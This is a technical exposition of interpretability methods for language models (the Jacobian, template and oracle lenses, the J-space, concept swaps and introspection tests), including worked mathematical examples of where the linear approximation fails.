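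Saini and colleagues fitted M on 100 unlabelled photographs in 35 seconds. Of the 384 directions in the early activation, the 64 most sensitive accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity, and the method compares two images mainly along those 64. On TID2013, a standard collection of distorted images with human ratings, this comparison had a correlation of 0.850 with the ratings, versus 0.784 when all 384 directions counted equally. The sensitive directions were also fairly stable. Those found by fitting M to one image had a median overlap of 0.72 with those found by fitting it to all 100, about the same as the overlap between two different ways of fitting a single image. The directions may be less stable in language models, since Shafran and Geva found that they vary considerably.

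A distance between two images doesn't need a sign because it is the same in either order, but a readout does. For the score of the word "spider", the mean squared effect would show that an activation matters without showing whether it makes the word more or less likely. It would be more useful alongside the ordinary mean. If the mean effect is 0 and the mean squared effect is 1, the activation has effects that cancel across contexts, whereas if both are 0, it has no effect in any of them.

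Grouping similar activations, as the J++-lens does, can keep effects of opposite sign from cancelling. The weights that combine its group averages can be negative, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. If the groups happened to separate the texts where an effect is 1 from those where it is −1, weights of ½ and −½ would give a combined effect of 1. But the lens would still use one matrix for all texts, so the readout would have the wrong sign in half of them. Keeping the groups separate when reading activations would avoid this, but would require several lens vectors per word.

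### Is what survives a general disposition?

The claim that averaging isolates a general disposition to verbalise a token is partly right. Averaging suppresses effects that vary from text to text, and the steering results show that the remaining effects are strong enough to produce the intended words in many models. But the average can't establish that these effects are general or that they amount to a disposition to verbalise.

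An effect can survive averaging even if it occurs in few texts. If a direction raises a word's score by 100 in 1% of texts and does nothing in the rest, its average effect is 1. Its context coherence is also 1, because the texts where it does nothing don't cancel any of the effect. A direction that matters only in computer code could therefore rank alongside one that has a modest effect everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues obtained similar results with the median, which would remove such a rare effect, so this is probably not a serious problem for the intermediates they tested, though it could be for specialised vocabulary.

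A lens vector represents the part of a word's sensitivity that is consistent across the texts used for fitting. A consistent effect on the word's score need not reflect readiness to talk about a concept, because the unembedding matrix assigns a ranked list of words to any direction, including one that only tracks grammar. Averaging can't show whether the vector also corresponds to something the model can report, so that has to be tested with experiments on the model's reports.

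The description also depends on the choice of texts. An effect that is consistent in text resembling a model's training data might be weak or reversed in long conversations, or when the model is playing a character. Fitting a separate lens to each kind of text and comparing each word's vectors across the lenses would show how far the disposition extends.

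## Where the linear approximation fails

The Jacobian lens replaces all the layers after ℓ with a single matrix, which can cause two errors. If the map from an activation to the output is curved, even the best straight line cannot match it exactly, and this leaves a curvature error. The averaged Jacobian may also differ from the slope of that best line, which adds a slope error. Neither error shrinks as the number of texts grows.

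### When the average slope is the best slope

The best line for predicting an output y from an activation h is the one with the smallest average squared error. With many entries, its slope, Cov(y, h) / Var(h), becomes a matrix:

W* = Cov(y, h) Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula contains no derivatives, yet by Stein's theorem, which Yan and colleagues apply to the lens, W* equals the averaged Jacobian J when the activations are Gaussian. The proof is short for a single entry with mean 0 and variance 1. Let f be the map from h to y, and let p(h) be the density of h, a curve that is high where values are common.

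1. The average slope is the integral of f′(h)p(h). Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, which gives −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh, provided that f(h)p(h) shrinks to zero for extreme values of h.
2. The Gaussian density is proportional to e^(−h²/2), so p′(h) = −h p(h).
3. Substituting this into the integral turns it into the average of f(h) × h. Because h has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is also the slope of the best line.

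Only the second step needs the Gaussian. With any other density, the average slope equals some other weighted average of f(h).

The same argument works with many entries. *Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013), a statistics paper that relies on the identity, lists the conditions under which the identity holds. The function must be differentiable, the average size of its derivatives must be finite, and Σ must be positive definite, meaning the activations vary at least a little in every direction.

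### A cube and a square

Take f(h) = h³, with a derivative of 3h². If h has mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is 3, whatever the distribution. The best slope is the average of h³ × h = h⁴, which does depend on the distribution. The table compares a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values:

| | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | 3 | 3 |
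| Best slope | 3 | 6 |
| Variance of the output | 15 | 90 |
| Squared error with the best slope | 6 | 54 |
| Squared error with the average derivative | 6 | 63 |

In the Gaussian case, the average derivative equals the slope of the best line, but that line still leaves 6 of the 15 units of variance unexplained, all of it curvature error. In the Laplace case, using the average derivative adds a slope error of 9. A few large activations raise the best slope because they produce the largest squared errors.

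A slope error requires both a curved map and a non-Gaussian distribution. If f is a straight line, its derivative is the best slope under any distribution. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the two slopes, but it can be loose. For the Laplace cube, the limit is about 9.5, while the true gap is 3.

The two slopes can also agree but both miss the effect of h. For example, f(h) = h² has derivative 2h. Under any distribution that is symmetric around 0, the slopes at h and −h cancel, so the average derivative is 0. The best slope is also 0, so there is no slope error, even in the Laplace case. A lens would show no effect, even though h completely determines the output. The curvature error equals the whole variance of the output, which is 2 for the Gaussian and 5 for the Laplace distribution.

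If the Gaussian's mean moves from 0 to 2, the average derivative of the same function becomes 4, and the best linear fit explains 16 of the 18 units of variance. Whether a network looks linear therefore depends on the range of its activations as well as its weights.

### Adding up the errors

For a lens with matrix J and the best possible constant term, the total squared error is:

curvature error + tr[(W* − J) Σ (W* − J)ᵀ]

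The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it sums the squared slope errors, with more weight on directions in which the activations vary more. The two parts add without a cross term because the best line's residual is uncorrelated with h. For the Laplace cube, the total is 54 + 3² × 1 = 63.

Yan and colleagues instead add the curvature error to the sum of the squared entries of W* − J, leaving out Σ. In general, this total equals the prediction error only if the activations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

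If a researcher doubles every recorded value of the Laplace activation, its variance becomes 4 and both slopes halve, to 3 and 1.5. The weighted slope error is still 1.5² × 4 = 9, but the unweighted error falls from 9 to 2.25, even though the network and the lens's predictions haven't changed. In a transformer, the unweighted sum could consist mostly of errors in directions in which the activations hardly vary.

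The lens has no constant term, which adds a further error equal to the squared distance between the average output and J times the average activation. For the square function with a mean input of 2, the average output is 5 and J times the average activation is 8, so the missing constant adds (5 − 8)² = 9 to a curvature error of only 2. It probably affects word lists less, because a constant is the same for every activation and can't be the reason one produces "spider" and another "ant".

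### The assumptions in a real model

Stein's theorem treats the rest of the context as fixed, so it did not apply to the earlier example, y = h + c, where the two slopes differed. Yan and colleagues' formulas have no term for the difference between the slopes.

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption. Transformer activations are heavy-tailed, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. To see the effect, suppose an entry is always 1 or −1. For the cube, the best slope is then 1 and the average derivative is 3. If the entry is instead 100 or −100 in one text out of every 10,000, the best slope rises to about 5,000, but the average derivative rises only to about 6.

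The cube exaggerates the problem, because transformers rescale activations before each layer, which limits the response to extreme values. The objection is still sound, and it weakens the claim that the lens approximates the best linear predictor. It is a weaker objection to the lens itself, since the tuned lens is closer to such a predictor but was worse at finding intermediates.

Yan and colleagues estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both shrank towards the output, and they report that the measured total error supported their theory. They conclude that the lens fails in early layers because the errors there are too large. The trend is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory, because almost any linear approximation would improve in later layers. The fewer layers remain, the closer the rest of the network comes to passing the activation on unchanged. Their total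 also leaves out the weights, so it doesn't show how much of the lens's prediction error comes from each source.

The template lens, which averages the activations just before a word appears, makes it more practical to compare the two sides of Stein's identity. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the average over all words from each word's average, then multiply by the inverse of Σ. Before inverting Σ, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it so that directions with almost no variance aren't amplified too much. The result would approximate the average gradient of the word's probability if the activations were Gaussian and nothing else affected the output, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly.

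Even so, the two lenses performed similarly on multihop prompts whose intermediates were single tokens. On one set of prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at showing the intermediate and modestly better at swapping it. On another set, the reverse was true. The violations of the theorem therefore don't seem to matter much for these tasks, although two sets of vectors can have similar success rates without being similar.

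### Small steps and large ones

The same limits apply when researchers use lens vectors to change an activation. A Jacobian is reliable only for small changes, and Yan and colleagues note that its useful range is smaller where the map is more curved.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* proves that a word's lens vector is the steepest direction to first order, even after averaging. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so for a small enough step, no other direction raises the word's average score faster. (This leaves aside the rescaling in the final normalisation.)

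For a large step, another direction may be better. Suppose that moving an activation by a along one direction and by b along another, at right angles to it, changes a word's average score by 2a − a² + b. The gradient at the starting point is (2, 1). Compare steps along the gradient with steps along the second direction alone:

| Length of step | Change in score along the gradient | Change in score along the second direction |
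|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.49 | 3 |

At length 3, the direction that was best for small steps lowers the score.

Coordinate swaps are large steps by design. If an activation has coefficients c_s and c_t along the lens vectors v_s and v_t of the source and target words, a swap moves it by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). A smaller step would make the linear prediction more accurate, but it would no longer replace one concept with the other. The gradient therefore can't guarantee that a swap will work, and a successful swap is evidence that the direction remains useful even at a distance where the linear approximation could have failed.

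Gurnee and colleagues compared two swap strengths in 192 trials, replacing a country, month, animal or number word in prompts such as "the capital of France is". The model's top answer became the one for the new word in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. After a failed swap, the model typically still gave its original answer, and the new one often appeared further down the ranking.

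Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the failed swaps moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. This would fit either a linear response, in which the new answer's score rises steadily until it overtakes the old answer's, or a response that stays flat up to some threshold and then changes abruptly. Increasing the swap strength in small steps and recording the scores, not only the top answer, could distinguish the two.

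### A switch in the middle layers

An experiment with mixed inputs shows that at least one response in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is abrupt. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country. In place of the country's starting vector, they inserted a mixture of two countries' vectors:

(1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

Using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at that position in each layer. They then measured how far each activation lay along the straight line from the pure-B activation (0) to the pure-A activation (1). This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens.

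In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one end until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to the other. (Layer numbers for this model are percentages of its depth, and the researchers sampled 25 layers, about four points apart.)

The transition went from gradual to switch-like over several layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured its width as the increase in α needed to move the activation from 10% to 90% of the way. This width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The part of the activation along the two countries' lens vectors had a somewhat narrower transition than the rest and reached its minimum width at an earlier layer.

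They also examined the value of α at which the average response was most evenly balanced. In early layers, the activation was near the halfway point in most sentences. By about half the model's depth, the part along the lens vectors was usually near 0 or 1, favoring one country in some sentences and the other in the rest. Much of the remaining activation was still near halfway, but it also split in later layers. Averaging over these sentences would give a halfway state that very few of them produced.

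The switch brings back the saturation problem for gradients. Suppose the response follows a sigmoid that rises from 10% to 90% as α increases by 0.11. Its slope is 10 at the midpoint but less than one ten-millionth at either end, whereas a proportional response has a slope of 1 everywhere. In an ordinary sentence about France, the activation starts at one end. Judging by the gradient there, moving the activation slightly towards China would have almost no effect, even though replacing France with China changes the response completely.

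Averaging over ordinary texts doesn't solve this, because they contain whole words and so mostly contribute gradients from the flat ends. It would work if the texts covered the whole range of mixtures, since the average slope from α = 0 to α = 1 is 1, the correct total. The derivatives for an early layer pass through the switch, so they may badly understate how much that layer's activation matters. Derivatives that start at layer 50 avoid this particular switch.

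This explanation goes beyond what the experiment tested. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the starting vectors, and only for countries. The results don't show whether a change made at layer 50, where researchers perform swaps, also has an abrupt effect.

### Unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens's lists are mostly noise. Few words stand out, and the top word stays the same from one token to the next only slightly more often than chance. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations. The early layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, because working them out takes several layers of processing. Alternatively, the concepts may be there in a form that the lens can't read, because the early layers are so far from the output.

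At these depths, the lens's vectors lie in a small part of the activation space, so many different activations must produce similar lists. In the extreme case, where all the vectors are multiples of a single direction, every activation would give one of only two rankings, depending on the sign of its component along that direction. The lens would miss anything the model represented outside this small part of the space, so an empty list doesn't show that the layer represents nothing.

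These limitations also don't prove that readable content exists. The tuned lens provides some evidence that it doesn't, since its learned matrix stays close to the identity in the early layers and almost all its advantage there comes from a constant. If a linear map could extract much about the next word from those activations, training should have produced one. But this evidence is only about the next word, and the missing content might concern words the model would use later or not at all.

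Arithmetic provides better evidence. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers are missing from the lens's lists in the first third of the network. The number 21 reaches the top at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues also used activation patching, which doesn't rely on a linear approximation, and found that the computation depended on these same depths. In this case, the early lists probably lack the intermediate results because the model hasn't computed them yet.

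The mixed-input experiment is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues take it as some evidence that the layer where the lists become readable matters in the model's own computation, because the switch also appears there when they measure it without the lens. The inference is fair, but the switch would also flatten the gradients that the lens uses for earlier layers, so one would expect a sharp change near layer 38 under either explanation.

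The same experiment does show that the lens can read some early activations. When the input was an unmixed country, its name began to appear in the lists after a few layers, well before layer 38. However, the country was the word the model was processing at that position, which is probably the easiest thing to read there. This result is weak evidence about whether the lens would find a concept the model had inferred.

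Probes could help decide between the explanations. A researcher could train a probe to find an inferred concept in an early layer, then use the probe's direction to swap that concept for another. If the model's answer changed to match while the Jacobian lens still showed nothing, the lens would have missed a concept that was present. If researchers found no such direction at that depth for a wide range of concepts, the early layers would more likely not contain them.

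## Breaking a state into a short list of concepts

Even in layers where the Jacobian lens gives readable lists, its top words are a poor summary of the concepts in an activation. The lens vectors of related words often overlap, so one concept can take up several places in the list. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that the top words for one direction related to numerical limits included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit".

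The table shows how this can hide a second concept. Suppose an activation is 3 times the lens vector for "spider" plus 2 times the one for "legs", which makes it (4.2, 0, 1.6):

| Word | Lens vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0, 0) | 4.20 |
| spiders | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 4.03 |
| legs | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 3.80 |

The top two words are "spider" and "spiders", although "spiders" was not used to build the activation. An alternative is to look for a combination of lens vectors that adds up to the activation. However, a vocabulary might have 250,000 tokens and the residual stream only 4,000 entries, and when vectors outnumber dimensions, many combinations give the same sum. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), the activation (3, 2) equals both 3a + 2b and a + 2c.

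Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors and no negative coefficients. This rules out most combinations, but not the two in the example.

### Gradient pursuit

Checking every possible set of words would take too long, since a vocabulary of 250,000 has about 31 billion pairs alone. Gradient pursuit instead picks one word at a time:

1. Start with no words. The residual, which is the part of the activation still to be explained, is the whole activation.
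2. Take the dot product of the residual with every lens vector, scaled to length 1, and add the word with the highest positive score.
3. Work out how to change the coefficients of all the chosen words so that the squared error falls fastest. This direction is a gradient, and its entry for each word is proportional to the dot product of the word's vector with the residual.
4. Move the coefficients in that direction by the amount that reduces the error most, and set any negative ones to zero.
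5. Subtract the new combination from the activation to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until there are k words.

In the spider example, the first round picks "spider" with a coefficient of 4.2, leaving a residual of (0, 0, 1.6). Against this residual, "spiders" scores 0 and "legs" scores 1.28, so the second round picks "legs". The coefficients are now 4.2 and 1.28, and repeating steps 3 to 5 without adding words moves them towards the true values of 3 and 2. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses a similar method, matching pursuit, and solves for the best nonnegative coefficients exactly, which gives 3 and 2 immediately.

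Picking words one at a time removes much of the redundancy, but it doesn't guarantee the best set. For the activation (3, 2), the procedure picks c first because its direction is closest to the activation's, and then adds a. It never finds 3a + 2b, which fits equally well. The model may therefore be using a concept even if the word for it is missing from the result.

A ranking of words by score and a nonnegative combination of words can complement each other. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both to interpret directions in a model. Its ranking includes the words with the lowest scores, which a nonnegative combination leaves out.

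### The J-space

For a given k, the J-space is the set of all activations that are nonnegative combinations of at most k lens vectors. With k = 1, it is one ray from the origin for each word. With k = 2, it also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays. In general, each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. Adding a point on the "spider" ray to one on the "legs" ray usually gives a point on neither, and the negative of an activation would generally need negative coefficients. The smallest subspace containing all the lens vectors would be no use here, because in the middle layers it is typically the whole residual stream. The J-space also differs from the subspace of the averaged Jacobian's strongest directions. As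 Ostrow and colleagues explain, each lens vector mixes those directions, and the decomposition selects a few of the mixtures, each labelled with a word.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, which gradient pursuit finds approximately. The rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. This split depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their choice of k as somewhat arbitrary. They usually set k to at most 25, and use 10 or 16 in some experiments. Their formal definition is looser than their description because it projects activations onto the span of k vectors, which allows negative coefficients.

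Under the same definition, two J-spaces, such as those built from different vocabularies, are close if they approximate the model's activations with nearly the same error. Very different spaces can therefore count as close. For example, the horizontal and vertical axes both approximate (1, 1) with an error of 1, although they capture different components of the activation.

### How many vectors, and how much of the activation

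Adding vectors never makes the fit worse, so a good fit alone doesn't show how many of the vectors are meaningful. By chance, the best of 250,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would account for about 0.5% of an activation's squared length, and 25 such directions for about 12%.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same decomposition with an equally large set of random directions. An activation's occupancy is the number of lens vectors that can be added before the next one improves the fit less than the next random direction does. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and then rose to a plateau with a median of about 25, though it varied considerably between contexts.

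At the median occupancy, the lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the random directions, so most of the variance lies outside the J-space. But as the theory of coherence showed, a direction's share of the variance does not indicate how strongly it affects the output.

Occupancy counts vectors, but several vectors may together represent one concept. To estimate how many separate items the J-space can represent, the researchers gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any layer in the middle band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present, and the count stayed flat as the list grew. At a single layer, the count was one or two.

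When the 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. After the single word "shark", the list already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". So many words can qualify because the count covers 14 sampled layers with 25 places each. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model is representing the category rather than recalling 80 separate items. The overlap between lens vectors supports this interpretation, because one general "animal" component would raise the scores of many animal words.

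When the category changed, the old words quickly dropped out of the list of concepts. After eight animals and a single colour, colour words dominated it. When the input was four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the list throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. The new category, not just the passage of time, seems to have displaced the old words.

Capacity also depends on what the model is doing with the content. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while following instructions to concentrate on two things. When these were both concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they were present at the same token about as often as expected by chance (46% against 53%). When they were a concept and a sum to work out, they appeared together much less often than expected by chance (9% against 29%). The share of trials in which the answer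 to the sum reached the lens's top five also fell from 95% to 72%.

### What lies outside

To find out what the rest of an activation contains, Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Unlike lens vectors, features don't come with words attached, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active.

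The researchers applied the lens to each feature's direction and used excess kurtosis to measure how sharply the scores peaked. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell-shaped distribution and high when a few scores are far from the rest. For example, it is about 95 if one word in a hundred scores 1 and the others score 0. A feature with high kurtosis points towards a few particular words.

The feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. It was active in phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". Features with low kurtosis mostly tracked syntax and formatting, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop (0.3) or the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5).

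A feature can also have high kurtosis because it triggers the next word. The researchers set aside features whose top ten lens words included the actual next token in more than 10% of their strongest activations. At any layer, at most about 15% of the features in the full dictionary passed this filter and exceeded the kurtosis baseline. This share depends on the dictionary, since an SAE may merge content from inside and outside the J-space into one feature. It could also be too low, because a feature for a concept with no single-token name may spread its score over many tokens.

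### Layer bands

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the arrangement of lens vectors from layer to layer. For each pair of layers, they measured how well the similarities between words at one layer matched those at the other. The layers formed an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. Four statistics changed at roughly the same boundaries:

| Statistic | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38–92 | Last few layers |
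|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Sharp rise |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near 0 | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby tokens, compared with chance | Little | Highest | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of dimensions needed to describe the lens vectors | Small | Most of the residual stream | Rises further |

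Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band of layers the workspace. The lists there are peaked, persist across tokens and mostly differ from the next-token prediction. In the final layers, which they call motor layers, the lists show what the model is about to write.

All four statistics come from the lens, but the mixed-input experiment gives some independent support for the boundary near layer 38. The later boundary is less certain because Gurnee and colleagues drew it after seeing the statistics and have no principled definition of where the workspace ends. The transitions were also more gradual in some other models.

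### Concepts without a token

The lens has one vector per token, so a concept without a single-token name can appear only in pieces or through related words. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. For blackmail, the lens gives fragments such as "black" and "ext" (from "extortion"). Swaps mostly failed when the original word's lens vector wasn't strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues think the single-token limit explains some of these failures, because the model may have represented the concept along a direction that matches no single token.

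A list of words also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that a spider has eight legs, or to three unrelated thoughts. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the J-space contains information about which entity fills which role (role-filler binding), such as the dog being the chaser in "the dog chased the cat". In both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.6-27B, probes trained on the J-space generally did worse than probes trained on a matched random subspace. Tuning the probes raised the J-space's accuracy to 0.645 at best, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for the random subspace. The models evidently represent some of this information, but the J-space isn't a particularly good place to find it.

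Some lists make no sense, even in the middle layers. They may reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or content that researchers fail to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

### Words and phrases of several tokens

The template lens addresses part of the vocabulary problem. Gurnee and colleagues built it for about 12,700 common words, using short passages that Claude wrote to end just before each word. On the blackmail example, it gave "blackmail" in full. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but doing the same with the Jacobian lens's vectors for the first token of each name did not.

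They then tested both lenses on 126 prompts whose unspoken intermediates were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens found longer intermediates much less often, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same pattern.

The template lens has its own errors. A few irrelevant words appear near the top in many texts, so the researchers removed them. Even when the vocabulary included the model's actual next word, that word was in the top ten at the final layer only 67% of the time. Each word also needs a few hundred runs of the model, and researchers have to choose the vocabulary in advance.

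The oracle lens removes the need for a fixed vocabulary. One trained model, the oracle, proposes phrases for an activation, and a second trained model turns each phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. During training, the oracle receives a higher reward when a nonnegative combination of these vectors reproduces the activation more closely. It produced "expose his affair and" for a blackmail scenario and "TypeError: dictionary changed" for faulty code. These phrases include relations that a list of single words leaves out, but the oracle is a language model and may have supplied some of the connecting words itself.

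In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in the activations. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% for the Jacobian lens, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to give every direction equal variance and didn't subtract what random directions would explain.

### Concepts without a human name

A larger vocabulary still consists of human words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Methods that start from human labels would miss these distinctions, so finding mostly familiar concepts may reflect the methods more than the models. The paper places the J-space within a wider set of internal representations, only some of which a model can put into words.

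Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. If there are infinitely many possible internal states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups but only countably many finite descriptions, so some divisions have no finite description. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that a model uses any of those divisions. A real network also has only finitely many states.

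Lying outside the J-space is not evidence that a feature is beyond human concepts either. People can easily describe "the first digit of a page range", although the lens has no token for it. The criticism does apply to the lens, however, because a distinction without a name could appear in its lists only as loosely related words or as one of the lists that make no sense.

### Shaped sparse autoencoders

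The averaged Jacobian can be used without a vocabulary. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues leave out the unembedding matrix, which ties directions to words. They reduce each activation to the averaged Jacobian's strongest directions and train an SAE on the result. The Jacobian determines which part of the activation matters, and the SAE learns its own directions within that part.

Their SAE first applies a learned linear map and shift to the activation. It then takes the dot product with every dictionary direction, keeps the k largest positive values, and uses the same directions to rebuild the activation. It picks all k directions at once, whereas gradient pursuit picks them one at a time and subtracts what the earlier choices explain before picking the next.

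They trained versions with and without the Jacobian step on Gemma 2 2B, using about 29 million tokens. On the same 36 classification tasks as before, probes limited to a few features did better with either version than with the existing SAEs in the main comparison. The two versions were usually about equal, so most of the improvement came from the new SAE design, although the Jacobian step helped consistently in one setting, at layer 12 with 80 active features. On the broader set of 113 tasks, the gains over existing SAEs were marginal, and one existing SAE did better at layer 20 with larger dictionaries.

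With the Jacobian step, 81% to 99% of the dictionary's features were active on at least one test token, compared with 62% to 89% without it. But the reconstructions made with the step preserved next-token prediction less well. Measured as before against activations set to zero, they recovered 89% to 94% of the loss, compared with 97% to 99% without it. Adding back the quiet directions raised their recovery to 99%.

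Even without the vocabulary, the method's evaluation still relies on human concepts. The classification tasks use categories such as sentiment and profession, and a language model labels the features with one-line explanations. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers try to name a feature only after showing that they can locate it reliably and that changing it has consistent effects. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues did not test the effects of changing individual features.

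## Do the located states match what the model reports?

Researchers can check a lens list by asking the model what it has in mind and comparing its answer with the list. This comparison is partly circular, because a word's lens vector is the direction that raises the word's score on average, and a verbal report consists of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the construction alone should produce some relationship. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses invited by Anthropic, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) also note that the J-space captures reportability by design.

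A match can support three claims. A state predicts a report if someone who sees "soccer" in the list can guess that the model will report "soccer". It causes the report if replacing "soccer" with "rugby" makes the model report "rugby". It makes the report true if the model reports that it was thinking of soccer and it was. A state can predict and cause a false report, just as a stuck fuel gauge can lead a driver to misreport how much fuel is in the tank.

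### What the construction guarantees

The guarantee covers only the average effect of small changes and, in the last layers, the agreement between the top of the list and the next word.

The construction doesn't guarantee that an activation contains the "soccer" vector before the model says the word, or that a full swap works in a particular prompt. It also doesn't guarantee that the model leaves a concept added to an activation unmentioned until a question calls for it, or that instructions can change what the list contains. Experiments on these points can therefore fail, which makes them informative. The construction also doesn't show whether a report is true.

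### Naming a chosen item

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, a country or an animal, and then name it in one word. They used fourteen categories and read the lens at the colon just before the answer. In the sports example, "Soccer" was strongly active at the last workspace layer, and the model answered "Soccer".

For each category, they ranked ten candidate answers by lens score and again by the model's next-token score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. With ten candidates, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.99, and swapping the first and last lowers it to 0.02. The correlations were typically high and increased towards the end of the workspace.

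The increase is expected from how the lens is constructed, because it approaches the model's own output at later layers. The high values at earlier layers are more informative, but they also come from the position where the model computes its next word. They don't show that the model selected a sport when instructed to think of one and then continued to represent it.

A smaller test examined predictions further ahead, using seven prompts in which the user asked the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. While the post-trained model was reading this message, the answer it would later give was already at or near the top of the lens. In the base model, which is the same network before its training as an assistant, it typically wasn't. A prediction from that far back can't simply reflect the next token. However, a model that nearly always gives the same answer to such a request could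 show that answer without having chosen anything. The activations on the user's message are also the same every time the model runs on the same prompt, so if repeated runs produced different answers, those activations could not have determined which one the model would give.

To test causation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the chosen item's lens vector for that of another item in the same category, at every token position. They used only new items outside the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across the categories, swaps reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's predictions.

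This result goes beyond the guarantee, because a swap is a large step in one particular context. But a swap at every position also acts at the colon, where it can raise the new word's score directly. So although the result shows that the lens vectors control the answer, it doesn't show that the answer came from a choice the model had stored earlier.

Another experiment suggests that naming depends mainly on the later part of the workspace. The prompts hinted at a concept, for example by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name the country or, in another version, a country the sentence did not describe. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and ablated the implied concept's lens vector either early in the workspace (layers 38–54) or late (layers 75–92).

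Late ablation made the model less likely to say "France" in both versions. Early ablation left naming largely intact but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Ablating another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The early state therefore matters for suppressing a word but seems unnecessary for ordinary naming. Naming depends on layers closer to the output, which is also where the construction guarantees the most.

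### Reporting an injected concept

A stronger test uses a concept that the model isn't about to mention. Gurnee and colleagues adapted a protocol from earlier research on introspection, meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal states. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. They also wrote the start of the model's reply, which claimed to detect a thought, so the model only had to name it.

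With nothing implanted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word had already ranked near the top of the lens output at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. This suggested that the model was drawing its answer from whatever the J-space held while it read the question.

The researchers then added a single lens vector throughout the user's message. When they injected "lightning", the model reported lightning. They repeated this with 100 concepts at different strengths and measured the reciprocal rank of the injected word, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. At effective strengths, the model named the injected concept in most trials.

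As a control, Gurnee and colleagues checked the other positions in the reply. The injection did not make the model say "lightning" before it had to name the thought. They conclude that a lens vector represents something the model can say under suitable conditions, but does not make the model say it unconditionally.

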